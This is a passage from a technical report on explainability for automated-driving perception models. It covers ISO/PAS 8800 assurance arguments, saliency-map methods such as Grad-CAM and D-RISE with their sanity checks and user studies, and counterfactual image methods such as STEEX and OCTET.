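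People who did not develop the model then assemble a separate set of images to test it. They include extreme conditions and combinations that trouble human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also use DeepCert, a method that combines testing with mathematical verification, to find how much they can alter an image before the model's performance falls below its threshold. The chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 as they add artificial haze to simulate fog, up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the example does not convert the haze level into a distance at which a driver could see the sign.

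The assurance argument develops in five fragments as the work proceeds. The table below paraphrases their main claims and adds a doubt an assessor could raise about each.

| Claim | Evidence in the example | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements suit the detector's role in the car | Safety analysis of the vehicle, definition of the ODD | Do several frames fail together? |
| The machine-learning requirements express the safety requirements | The 0.90 threshold, the six features | Does 0.90 ensure 95% detection, and do other features matter? |
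| The data are suitable | Five data requirements and the checks on them | Does synthetic glare resemble real glare? |
| The engineers developed and selected the model soundly | Development log, internal test results | Did the network learn the sign, or something that usually appears with it? |
| The model meets its requirements | Independent test images, the haze analysis | Will it behave similarly in untested conditions? |

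None of this evidence explains the network. The log records why the engineers chose a model, but not which factors led to the model's outputs. The haze analysis comes closest, because it shows how much one factor lowers performance. ISO/IEC TS 6254 includes error analysis and ablation (removing part of a model or its input to see what changes) among the approaches to explainability, so one could stretch the term to cover the haze result. But the analysis measures the effect of a factor that people had already chosen, so it could not reveal that the detector relies on the pole under the sign.

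Hawkins describes a single pass through a simplified example, but a real project would repeat each stage several times. If the detector performed too poorly in fog, the engineers could add data, change the design or restrict the car to lighter fog, all without knowing why fog makes the detector perform worse.

### What manufacturers must do and what they may do

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformity. ISO/PAS 8800 has such requirements in its main clauses, but all eight annexes are informative, meaning that they contain no requirements. Explanation methods appear mainly in the annexes. Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft has entries on verifying feature selection (whether a model uses suitable features of its input), on attention or saliency maps, and on interpretable latent features (internal features to which people can assign a meaning).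 All three are in a list of training measures that also includes routine techniques such as data augmentation. A company can conform to the specification without using any of them.

Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 discusses the safety-related properties of AI systems, and *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that it treats explainability as one of them. According to ISO's summary of the specification, these properties "can be used" to construct a convincing safety claim. A manufacturer may therefore cite explainability in its safety argument, but may also rely on other properties.

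The binding requirements that Hawkins reproduces do not mention explaining an output, although several involve finding causes. Engineers must look for possible insufficiencies and their root causes in the safety analysis of the dataset. They must also trace each refined safety requirement either to a higher-level requirement, assumption or critical scenario, or to the factors behind a functional insufficiency. They must analyse the AI system's outputs for safety, but need to analyse its architectural elements only "where reasonably practicable". A company could argue that analysing the inside of a network with millions of weights in detail is not practicable.

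Explanation methods have a more definite use in meeting the requirement that verification provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A detector that recognises stop signs partly by their poles has an unintended property, and ordinary test images won't reveal it if nearly every sign in them stands on a pole. The car might miss a temporary sign that road workers have tied to a fence. Engineers could find this property by testing the detector on signs without poles, if they thought of it, or by using a method that shows which parts of the image influenced the output.

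*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as directly addressing neural networks' lack of explainability, among other weaknesses. The remedies it mentions are redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. None of these makes a network easier to explain, but they can make a car safer, mostly by compensating for the missing explanation. For example, a map of stop-sign locations can protect the car whether the detector failed because of glare or a missing pole.

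### Does the standard require causal evidence?

Priyadershi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA read the specification more strictly. Clause 13 requires a safety analysis that identifies AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies. They take this to require evidence of a directed chain of causes from a condition in the world to dangerous behaviour. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, divides a model's output among its input features and ranks them by their contribution. They argue that even when SHAP works well, its ranking does not show such a chain.

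The researchers derive 19 criteria for evidence from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a University of York guide to machine-learning safety. They score six classes of explanation method on each criterion, giving two points if the type of output satisfies it, one if it partly does and none if it cannot. Structural causal models, which represent causes and effects as arrows with an estimated strength, satisfy 16 criteria and partly satisfy the other three. SHAP satisfies four, and Grad-CAM, a common way to produce saliency maps, satisfies two. For hazard identification, the causal models score all eight available points, and the best method without a causal model scores three. The researchers conclude that causal methods are necessary for identifying hazards, investigating incidents and managing data.

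Much of this result follows from how the researchers wrote the criteria. One criterion requires a directed chain, which a causal model has by definition, even if its arrows are wrong. Another requires control of confounding (a third factor influencing both the supposed cause and the effect). The researchers based this second criterion on the specification's table of analysis techniques, which includes Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilistic dependence). They acknowledge that they interpreted "causal" in a strict statistical sense and that other readings would favour particular methods less. They also did the scoring themselves.

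Their experiment further weakens the case for causal models. It used a driving model that produces a path and a written reason, and 1,996 recorded clips, each in its original form and in 39 altered versions. The alterations were fog, rain, darkness, excess brightness, noise, motion blur and a blocked sensor. At the strictest statistical setting, the fitted causal model linked only three of the seven kinds of alteration to changes in the path. A simple comparison of the original and altered clips detected effects from all seven.

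Priyadershi and colleagues altered the clips themselves and kept everything else the same, so that simple comparison was a controlled experiment. They class it as evidence of association, but a controlled experiment is usually the best evidence of cause and effect. An engineer can do the same for the stop sign by adding glare to otherwise identical images and checking whether the score falls. If it does, and the planner ignores signs with low scores, the engineer has linked glare to the dangerous behaviour without using any explanation method.

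One clip shows how a ranked list may still mislead. The car was approaching a stop signal at low speed, and excess brightness moved its planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the influences, behind several features of the path's shape. The driving model's written reason did not change. SHAP's ranking was based on a separate statistical model that accounted for only about 12% of the variation in path changes, so a better model might have produced a better ranking. But a manufacturer that put this ranking in its safety case would have directed the assessor away from the actual cause.

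### Which gap an explanation could fill

A test is most informative when engineers can control the conditions, observe what happens inside the component and repeat the result. Tests of the stop-sign detector are easy to repeat, at least with stored images, because the same network gives practically the same output for the same image. Synthetic glare lets engineers control the angle of the sun, but makes the images somewhat less realistic. Observation is the weak point, because engineers can't tell from the numbers inside the network whether it responded to the red octagon, the word on it or the pole. A faithful explanation would improve observation, but not control or repetition.

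Better observation would help most with two of the doubts in the table, whether the six features are complete and whether the network learned the sign itself. If an explanation method suggested that poles matter, the engineers could photograph signs without poles and measure the effect. The evidence would come from those tests, and the explanation would only help the engineers choose what to photograph. Some wrong suggestions would matter little, since the tests would expose them with little effort.

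A reassuring explanation is much weaker evidence. Even if a manufacturer shows an assessor a hundred heat maps that highlight the octagon, the detector may use other features in other images, or the maps may not reflect what it computed, a problem that the next section examines. To support the claim that the detector relies on the sign itself, the manufacturer would need evidence that the heat-map method reliably reveals other influences when they exist. For example, it could deliberately train a second detector to depend on poles and check whether the method detects this.

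An explanation also cannot fix faulty requirements. If engineers base the requirements on the wrong assumption that errors in successive frames are independent, even a perfect explanation of the network's output on any single frame will not correct that assumption.

### Related standards and the next edition

Several related documents cover explanation or safety arguments in somewhat more depth. ISO/TS 5083 concerns the safety of automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on AI in safety functions for all industries and sorts AI technologies partly by how well existing safety standards can be applied to them. TS 6254 is the most useful for choosing an explanation method, since it describes the families of methods, the forms an explanation can take and ways to evaluate it. But it is not specific to vehicles and does not determine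 how much an explanation should count in a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, identifies problems of neural networks, such as their vulnerability to deliberately manipulated inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. An explanation could form part of that justification.

ISO plans to replace the 2024 specification with a series of full international standards. In March 2026 it abandoned an earlier proposal for a second part, and on 7 October it registered two new projects. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements that apply to any AI technology, and later parts are to add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. A requirement to explain neural networks would fit better in one of those later parts.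 Two technical reports have also been in preparation since June. One is on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive cases, and the other, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), is on how to evaluate AI safety.

### Whether good statistics are enough

Some engineers doubt that a safety case needs explanations. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats machine learning separately only where necessary, because the framework's statistical methods work largely regardless of the technology. Nolte and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the open world rather than to AI, since no developer can foresee every situation a car will meet, whatever software it runs. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues more generally that systems can be useful even when people only partly understand how they work.

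A company needs about 30,000 independent approaches to stop signs without a miss to be 95% confident that its car misses fewer than one in 10,000. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, that takes 150,000 miles of driving, a small fraction of the more than 200 million autonomous miles Waymo has driven. If these approaches are a fair sample of the conditions the car will face, they will include low sun, stickers and signs on fences in the right proportions, even if nobody thought to test for them. The figure also remains valid when errors in successive frames are correlated, because it counts approaches rather than frames.

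If the acceptable risk were much lower, such as one missed sign in ten million, the same calculation would require 150 million miles of driving, and the results would not carry over to a retrained network. The company can test the retrained network on recorded approaches, but if it keeps adjusting the network until it passes the same recordings, passing no longer predicts performance on new approaches. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* likewise warns that machine learning needs extra care because of overfitting, in which a model fits its data too closely.

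Monitoring after launch can catch some of what the tests missed, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on measures during operation, including field data and retraining. But a missed stop sign is easy to overlook because it usually causes no incident. The company could compare the detector's output with a map of known signs. This would reveal most misses without explaining the network, but it would not help with the temporary sign on the fence, which is not on the map.

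For a detector that has been tested over enough distance where it will be used, these statistics are better evidence than any current explanation of its network. They are weaker evidence when conditions change. Hawkins's detector was trained on German roads, where stop signs normally stand on the right, but would be used in the UK, where they normally stand on the left. If engineers could show that it responds to the face of the sign and not to its surroundings, they would have a reason to expect the German results to hold in the UK. They would still have to confirm this with a trial on British roads, but they could choose the test junctions far more sensibly.

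## Heat maps over camera images

Engineers often start with a saliency map, or heat map, to find out whether a detector responds to the face of a stop sign or to the pole under it. Such maps have exposed defects in vision models. But some popular methods produce convincing maps that barely depend on what the network has learned, and people often overlook a defect even when the map is good.

### Making a map with Grad-CAM

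Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most widely used methods. It works on a late layer of the network, in which each feature still has a position in the image. Each feature k forms a small grid of numbers, its feature map Aᵏ, with high values where the feature is present. The method takes the score y for one class, such as "pedestrian", and calculates how much y would change if the number in each cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The average gradient over all Z cells of a feature map is the feature's weight:

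αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a network divides the image of the pedestrian at dusk into only four cells, with the van on the left and the visible part of the pedestrian on the right. Feature 1 responds to heads and shoulders, and feature 2 responds to flat metal panels.

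| Cell | Feature 1 | Its gradient | Feature 2 | Its gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (van) | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Top right (pedestrian) | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom left (van) | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right (pedestrian) | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The gradients of feature 1 average 0.3 and those of feature 2 average −0.2, so the weighted sum in the top right cell is 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. Software stretches the finished grid over the photograph and colours it, so the pedestrian appears bright and the van dark.

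This map is little help in explaining why a detector missed the pedestrian. The van lowered the score, but the last step set its negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. It would give the van's cells 1.0 and 0.6 and the pedestrian's cells zero, so an engineer investigating the miss could see what lowered the score. The averaging step can also hide relevant features, because a feature that raises the score in one cell and lowers it equally in another gets a weight of zero and disappears from the map.

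### From one score to many boxes

Grad-CAM explains a single number, whereas a detector produces many boxes, each with a position, class probabilities and often a separate score for whether it contains any object. If the detector proposes no box for a pedestrian, there is no score from which to calculate a gradient. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) solves this with D-RISE, which needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. D-RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and measures how closely the detector's output still matches the detection being explained.

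The user specifies a target box and its class. For each masked image, D-RISE compares the target with every box the detector proposes:

similarity = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class probabilities × object score

The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Because the three factors are multiplied, a box in the right place with the wrong class gets a low similarity. The highest similarity becomes the mask's weight. If a mask hides part of the road and the best remaining box has factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the weight is 0.36. If another mask hides the pedestrian's head and the factors fall to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weight is 0.03. D-RISE multiplies each mask by its weight and adds up the results, so the heat map highlights areas that were usually visible when the detector still found the pedestrian.

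A person can also draw the target box around an object the detector missed. If the van had lowered the score for the pedestrian behind it, masks that hide the van would get higher weights, and the van would appear as a cold patch. But no mask can uncover the pedestrian's legs, so the map cannot show whether the score would have been higher with the legs in view. Testing that would require an edited image.

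With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another on a powerful graphics card. That is too slow to use in a moving car but fast enough for investigating a crash afterwards.

Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors often use context outside an object's bounding box, such as ski poles to detect skis or a tap to detect a sink. Heat outside the pedestrian therefore doesn't always indicate a defect. A zebra crossing makes a pedestrian more likely, although a detector that depended on one would miss people who cross elsewhere.

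### Scrambling the network

A map that highlights the pedestrian looks right to most people because they expect the pedestrian to matter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a map depends on the network at all. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made new maps along the way. In the label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A faithful method should produce clearly different maps in both tests.

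| Method | Result of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | The map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes substantially |
| Guided Backprop (gradients with negative values removed at each layer) | The map hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop) | The map hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients (gradients summed while the image fades in from a blank one) | The values change, but the object's outline remains visible |

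The maps from Guided Backprop resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Such a map could show a sharp outline of a pedestrian even if the network had never been trained to recognize pedestrians.

Later work has disputed how much the tests prove. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the result of the weight test depends on the images used, and Guided Backprop passes a modified version in which each image contains several objects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for its task. The tests still expose flaws in new methods. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a method called SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the researchers randomised a network's last three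 layers.

For object detectors, the choice of detector may matter more than the choice of explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied four methods to three detectors and rated how strongly the maps changed when the detector's weights were scrambled. EfficientDet-D0 got the top score of 7 with every method. Faster R-CNN got 5 with two methods but only 1 with Guided Backprop and its smoothed version, which produced a checkerboard pattern. The ratings were subjective and based on 15 images, so they are not a reliable ranking, but they are a reason to test each combination of detector and method.

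### Tests on driving models in 2026

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested heat maps on copies of a steering model for which they knew what part of the image the model used. Their method searches for a small change to the image that shifts the model's output by a set amount, and maps how much each pixel had to change. They retrained one copy to steer by the brightness of a small patch in the top left corner. Its output then followed the patch almost perfectly and hardly changed when they varied the road. They trained another copy with the same patches but set their brightness at random, so it had to keep using the road.

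On 60 new images, the patch received 3.5 times the share of heat expected by chance in the first copy and 0.7 times in the copy that used the road, so the method detected the planted defect. But the patch covered only 4.9% of the image and therefore held only about 17% of the first copy's heat. The other 83% lay on areas that had almost no influence on the steering. The patch would probably stand out, since it was about four times as hot as the rest on average, but anyone who took the remaining heat as a sign of what influenced the steering would be misled.

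In the weight test, Safaei and colleagues scrambled every layer of the steering model, but its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals. They also used two methods to measure how far the heat moved between a real photograph and its synthetic counterpart. The two measurements agreed well for a network that marks the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87), but hardly at all for the steering model (0.13) or a network that marks lane lines (0.11).

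*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) examined the deletion test, a common measure of faithfulness. Software blacks out the hottest pixels first and records how the detection score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The test covered 600 pedestrians from two sets of driving videos, all found by the same detector. The area averaged 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM, a faster method that does not target a particular detection, so D-RISE was clearly more faithful by this measure.

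The measure is most misleading for pedestrians whom the detector barely recognises, because it depends on the initial score. If a score starts at 0.8 and falls steadily to zero, the average height of the curve is 0.4. If it starts at 0.2 and never falls, the average is 0.2, which counts as better even though the map has identified nothing that affects the score. Florez-Zela found a correlation of 0.76 between the area under the curve and the initial score. Even among pedestrians with similar initial scores, D-RISE did worse on one set of videos than on the other, except at the highest and lowest scores. A manufacturer that validates its maps in one city therefore can't assume they are equally faithful in another.

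Blacking out pixels also creates images unlike any the detector was trained on, so the black patches themselves may cause part of the drop in score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of such tests depend on what replaces the deleted pixels and how large the deleted pieces are.

### The husky and the flute

Even a perfectly faithful heat map leaves out much of what people want from an explanation. ITF reproduces two heat maps that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made for one photograph of a husky. One shows the evidence for the class "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet both highlight nearly the same part of the dog.

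Both maps may be correct, because the network may well compute both scores from the same pixels. The maps show where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network computed from them or why the result favours a dog over a flute. Similarly, a reliable map of a stop sign could show that the pole had little influence, but not whether the detector responded to the sign's colour, its shape or the word on it. A detector that relied on colour alone might stop the car for a red advertisement.

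Investigators often need to know why a network chose one class over another. In Tempe, they would have wanted to know why the software classified the woman as a bicycle rather than a pedestrian. A map that highlighted her and her bicycle for both classes would not have helped. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) find in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that existing measures of faithfulness largely neglect such comparisons, and that researchers have not agreed on what saliency maps are for.

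### Do heat maps help people find faults?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were fit for use. Some classifiers relied on a signal that the researchers had planted in the training images. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about such signals but not the other. Participants used heat maps, one of two other types of explanation, or the predictions alone to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier.

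None of the explanations helped the people who had received no warning. Among those who had, only a method that measures the influence of a concept chosen by the user helped, and only when the signal was visible. Heat maps did not reliably help either group. In separate tests without participants, heat maps could also make a model appear to rely on a planted signal when it did not.

Even an accurate heat map may not help people judge a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), heat maps closely matched a planted background, scoring 0.78 to 0.98 on one similarity measure where 1 means identical, but participants were still unsure whether to recommend the models.

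In an earlier, more encouraging study, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people heat maps from two networks that had made the same correct predictions, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the more accurate network, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backprop. Both methods later failed the weight test. The participants may have been reacting to differences in the networks' architecture, which can affect such maps even when the weights are random.

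*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, found that heat maps sometimes improve people's performance but often make no difference or harm it. They helped more often when people were judging the AI than when they were judging the image, but even in judging the AI, they usually helped only when it was wrong. This is somewhat encouraging for engineers, who mostly study a detector's errors. The choice of heat-map method made surprisingly little difference.

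### A cheap check for the wrong evidence

The best argument for heat maps is that they are easy to produce and sometimes reveal a mistake that accuracy figures hide. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but got only 82% right on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to suspect that the network was using gender. Evidence for this came from the training images, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and from retraining. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

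The same check can expose reliance on the background. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier trained on images in which a white square in the corner always meant "automobile". Its accuracy was 98% with the square and 63% without it. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the square in every marked image.

Both defects had a separate, visible location that a person could recognise as wrong. The same is true of the pole under a stop sign. It is not true of glare on the face of the sign, because a map that highlights the sign looks much the same whether the detector is responding to the sign itself or to the glare. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses heat maps to examine whether a steering model responds to suitable road features after retraining for left-hand traffic. Engineers could run a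 similar check before moving Hawkins's detector from German to British roads.

### What the four askers can do with a heat map

Heat maps are most useful to the development engineer, who can test any suspicion they raise, such as reliance on the pole, and loses little time if it is wrong. The engineer should still run the weight test on the actual detector, because an uninformative map can also lead them to stop looking for a fault too early.

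An approval assessor should treat heat maps as possible grounds for objection but hardly ever as reassurance. Safaei and colleagues recommend interpreting their own method's results in a similar way. If a detector relies on different evidence in simulated and real images, an assessor has reason to doubt the simulation, but a good match removes only one of many concerns. If a manufacturer includes heat maps in its safety case, as ISO/PAS 8800 allows, the assessor should ask who chose the images, whether the method found planted defects in this detector, and whether anyone validated the method within the ODD.

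A heat map can suggest what a crash investigator should test next, but the investigator should not report it as the cause. Investigators often need to explain a weak score, such as 0.17, and the deletion test is least able to confirm that a map is faithful when the score is weak. The investigator should therefore compare maps from at least two methods. If D-RISE showed the van as a cold patch and the reversed Grad-CAM highlighted it, the van would be worth testing further. If the maps disagreed, the investigator would have learned little about the pedestrian.

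Occupants and injured people gain the least from heat maps. Müller notes that the maps often increase people's stated trust in an AI system without improving the results they achieve with it, which makes them a poor way to show an occupant how far to rely on the car. A map that brightly highlights an injured cyclist could mislead them, since it may look like proof that the shuttle recognised them. Maps that engineers made before the crash could be more useful to the cyclist's lawyer. If those maps repeatedly highlighted the wrong part of the image and nobody followed this up, they would help show that the manufacturer had reason to suspect a defect.

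## Counterfactual images of road scenes: STEEX, OCTET and SAFE

A heat map can show that a network used the traffic light, but not that the red colour mattered. A counterfactual explanation can show this. It is a minimally and meaningfully changed version of an input for which the model gives a different, specified output. If changing only the light from red to green changes the output from "stop" to "go", the colour mattered. The methods STEEX, OCTET and SAFE produce such images for road scenes. They mainly explain classifiers that predict from a single image whether a car may drive on. Their published experiments do not include an object detector such as BEVDet.

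### An explanation without opening the model

Counterfactual explanations began as an answer to a legal problem. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation of automated decisions. They wrote that even a binding right would cover few decisions, that companies would resist it to protect trade secrets, and that laypeople would struggle to follow an account of the model's workings. They proposed instead telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant can learn this without seeing the model's weights. The statement describes only the model, so it can be true even if income is unrelated to whether people repay.

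Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. A loan applicant might do all three. An injured cyclist might be told, "The shuttle would have braked if you had worn a yellow jacket." That counterfactual may be correct, but the manufacturer, not the cyclist, should act on it.

To find a counterfactual, software searches for the changed input x′ that minimises

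λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x the original input, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term is the gap between the model's output and the desired one, and the second is the size of the change. The number λ sets how much the gap counts, and the software raises it until the output is close enough to y′. Training a network involves a similar search, but this one adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed.

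### Three ways to make one model drive on

Suppose a simple model stops the car when 3p + 2r − 2 is positive, where p is the visible share of a pedestrian and r is the brightness of a red light, both between 0 and 1. In one scene, p is 0.6 and r is 0.4, so the score is 1.8 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.6 and the car stops. The decision boundary is where the score is zero. If the search uses the squared straight-line distance with a target score of zero, λ = 1 only lowers the score to about 0.04, so the car still stops. With λ = 100, the score falls to about 0.0005, which is practically on the boundary.

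The scene can reach the boundary in many ways, including these three:

| Change | p | r | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance | Sum of the scaled changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide more of the pedestrian | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.20** | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Dim the light | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **1.0** |
| Do both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | **0.17** | 1.7 |

All three are valid counterfactuals, and each is the smallest change by one of the measures. The last column follows Wachter and colleagues' recommendation to divide each change by the amount the feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation). The table assumes a deviation of 0.1 for the pedestrian and 0.3 for the light, so a change in the light counts for less than an equal change in the pedestrian.

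An engineer would draw different conclusions from each counterfactual. Hiding more of the pedestrian suggests that the model needs more training images of half-hidden people. Dimming the light reveals a worse problem, that the model would drive towards a person who is 60% visible once the light is faint enough. The combined change suggests that neither feature was decisive. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because a feature that stays the same in one may still have influenced the decision.

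Even all three together would not reveal this model's most dangerous fault, which is that the car drives through the brightest possible red light when there is no pedestrian, because the score is 2 − 2 = 0. A search for small changes would not find this situation because it is too far from the original scene.

The choice of distance matters just as much with real data. Wachter and colleagues explained a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades by searching for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. For one student, the search with a plain squared distance lowered the earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the entrance exam score. With a scaled distance, it lowered the grade average only to 3.0 and the exam score from 39 to 34. Some counterfactuals also gave race, which was coded as 0 or 1 in the data, impossible values such as 0.3 or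 −0.4 until the researchers restricted it to 0 and 1.

### Why the same search turns photographs into noise

Impossible inputs are a much bigger problem in photographs. A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels contains 393,216 numbers. Suppose that raising any one of them by one brightness step out of 255 shifts a model's score by two millionths, upwards for some numbers and downwards for others. If the software changes every number by one step in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 0.79. That is enough to turn a score of 0.6 negative and make the car drive on, although nobody could see the difference between the two images. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but they often behave much like it over such small changes.

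Researchers call the result an adversarial example. It satisfies the formula because the output is different and the distance is tiny. Wachter and colleagues call it "a counterfactual by a different name" and suggest that such images fall just outside the space of real ones. They concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for photographs until researchers could describe that space better. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) also find the two formally equivalent and say the difference lies in their meaning. An engineer can understand and act on "the light was red", but not a pattern of invisible brightness changes. The pattern shows that the model is fragile, but not whether it needs more training images of traffic lights.

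Later methods keep the formula but restrict the search to realistic images. They use a generator, a second network that has learned to turn a code (a string of numbers) into a picture resembling its training images. The software searches for a code z instead of searching for pixels directly:

minimise L(f(G(z)), y′) + λ d(z, z₀)

G(z) is the picture the generator produces from the code z, z₀ is the code of the original photograph, and L is small when the model gives the desired output. In this version λ multiplies the distance, so a larger λ keeps the picture closer to the original. If the generator can produce red and green lights but not the adversarial pattern, the search has to change the light.

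This does not always work. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, searched the codes of a network that compresses and restores images and got only invisible, adversarial changes. The code also has to be organised so that small changes to it produce changes people would recognise. STEEX and OCTET organise it differently.

### STEEX: the same layout with a different appearance

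Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, keep every object in its place and change only how things look. They explain a classifier that takes one image and outputs "move forward" or "stop/slow down". It learned this from BDD-OIA, a set of 20,000 driving scenes with labels for the actions the situation allows. The researchers tested their method on images from the related BDD100K dataset, at a resolution of 512 by 256 pixels. STEEX works in four steps:

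1. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. The result is the layout of the scene.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each class in a separate code.
3. A generator redraws the scene from the layout and the codes.
4. The software adjusts the codes in 100 small steps to make the classifier give the other output. The layout and all the networks stay fixed.

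The loss in the last step is

−log P(y′) + 0.3 Σ ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²

where P(y′) is the probability the classifier gives to the desired output, z_c is the new code for class c and z_c⁰ is the original one. If the probability of "move forward" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first term falls from 2.30 to 0.11. The change therefore lowers the total loss only if the squared changes to the codes add up to less than about 7.3.

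The classifier gave the desired output for more than 99.5% of the finished images. Adversarial noise could achieve that too, so Jacob and colleagues also measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features a recognition network extracts from two sets of images. Identical sets score 0. STEEX scored 58.8 on road scenes, and an earlier method, Progressive Exaggeration, scored 141.6. Another earlier method, DiVE, produced almost uniformly grey pictures. On portraits, which are much simpler, STEEX scored between 10.2 and 26.8.

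In one example, STEEX turned a traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, which left it unclear whether both changes were necessary to alter the classifier's decision. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the user choose which classes may change. When they allowed only the traffic light to change, the classifier switched to "move forward" even though a stopped car was blocking the way. An engineer would want to find this fault, and a heat map that highlighted both the light and the car could easily have hidden it. When they allowed only the buildings to change in other scenes, they found that a green gleam on a facade could produce "move forward" and a red gleam "stop".

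STEEX also tests whether its explanations match what a model really uses. It trains three classifiers to judge whether a person in a portrait is young, one from the top of the face, one from the middle and one from the bottom. The explanations mostly change the hair for the first classifier, the wrinkles for the second, and the neck and facial hair for the third. This is good evidence of faithfulness, but STEEX does not repeat the test with road scenes, where small objects are harder to redraw.

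The fixed layout makes the changes easy to follow, but it rules out many explanations. STEEX cannot move a pedestrian, remove a van or bring the car ahead closer. It also has only one code for all the cars in a scene, so it tends to change every car even when only one matters.

### OCTET: objects that can move

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed layout with 40 "blobs". Each blob is an ellipse with five spatial values (two for its centre and one each for size, aspect ratio and angle) and a list of numbers for its appearance. A generator called BlobGAN turns the blobs into a road scene. A blob disappears when its size value is zero or below, so the software can remove or add an object by changing only that value.

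The generator was trained without labels for what each blob should represent, so OCTET does not need the hand-labelled layouts required to train STEEX, although training the generator took 17 days on a powerful graphics card. To find out what the blobs represented, Zemni and colleagues removed one at a time and counted how many pixels of each class disappeared. Six of the 40 blobs were mostly cars, and one of those usually appeared in the middle of the road.

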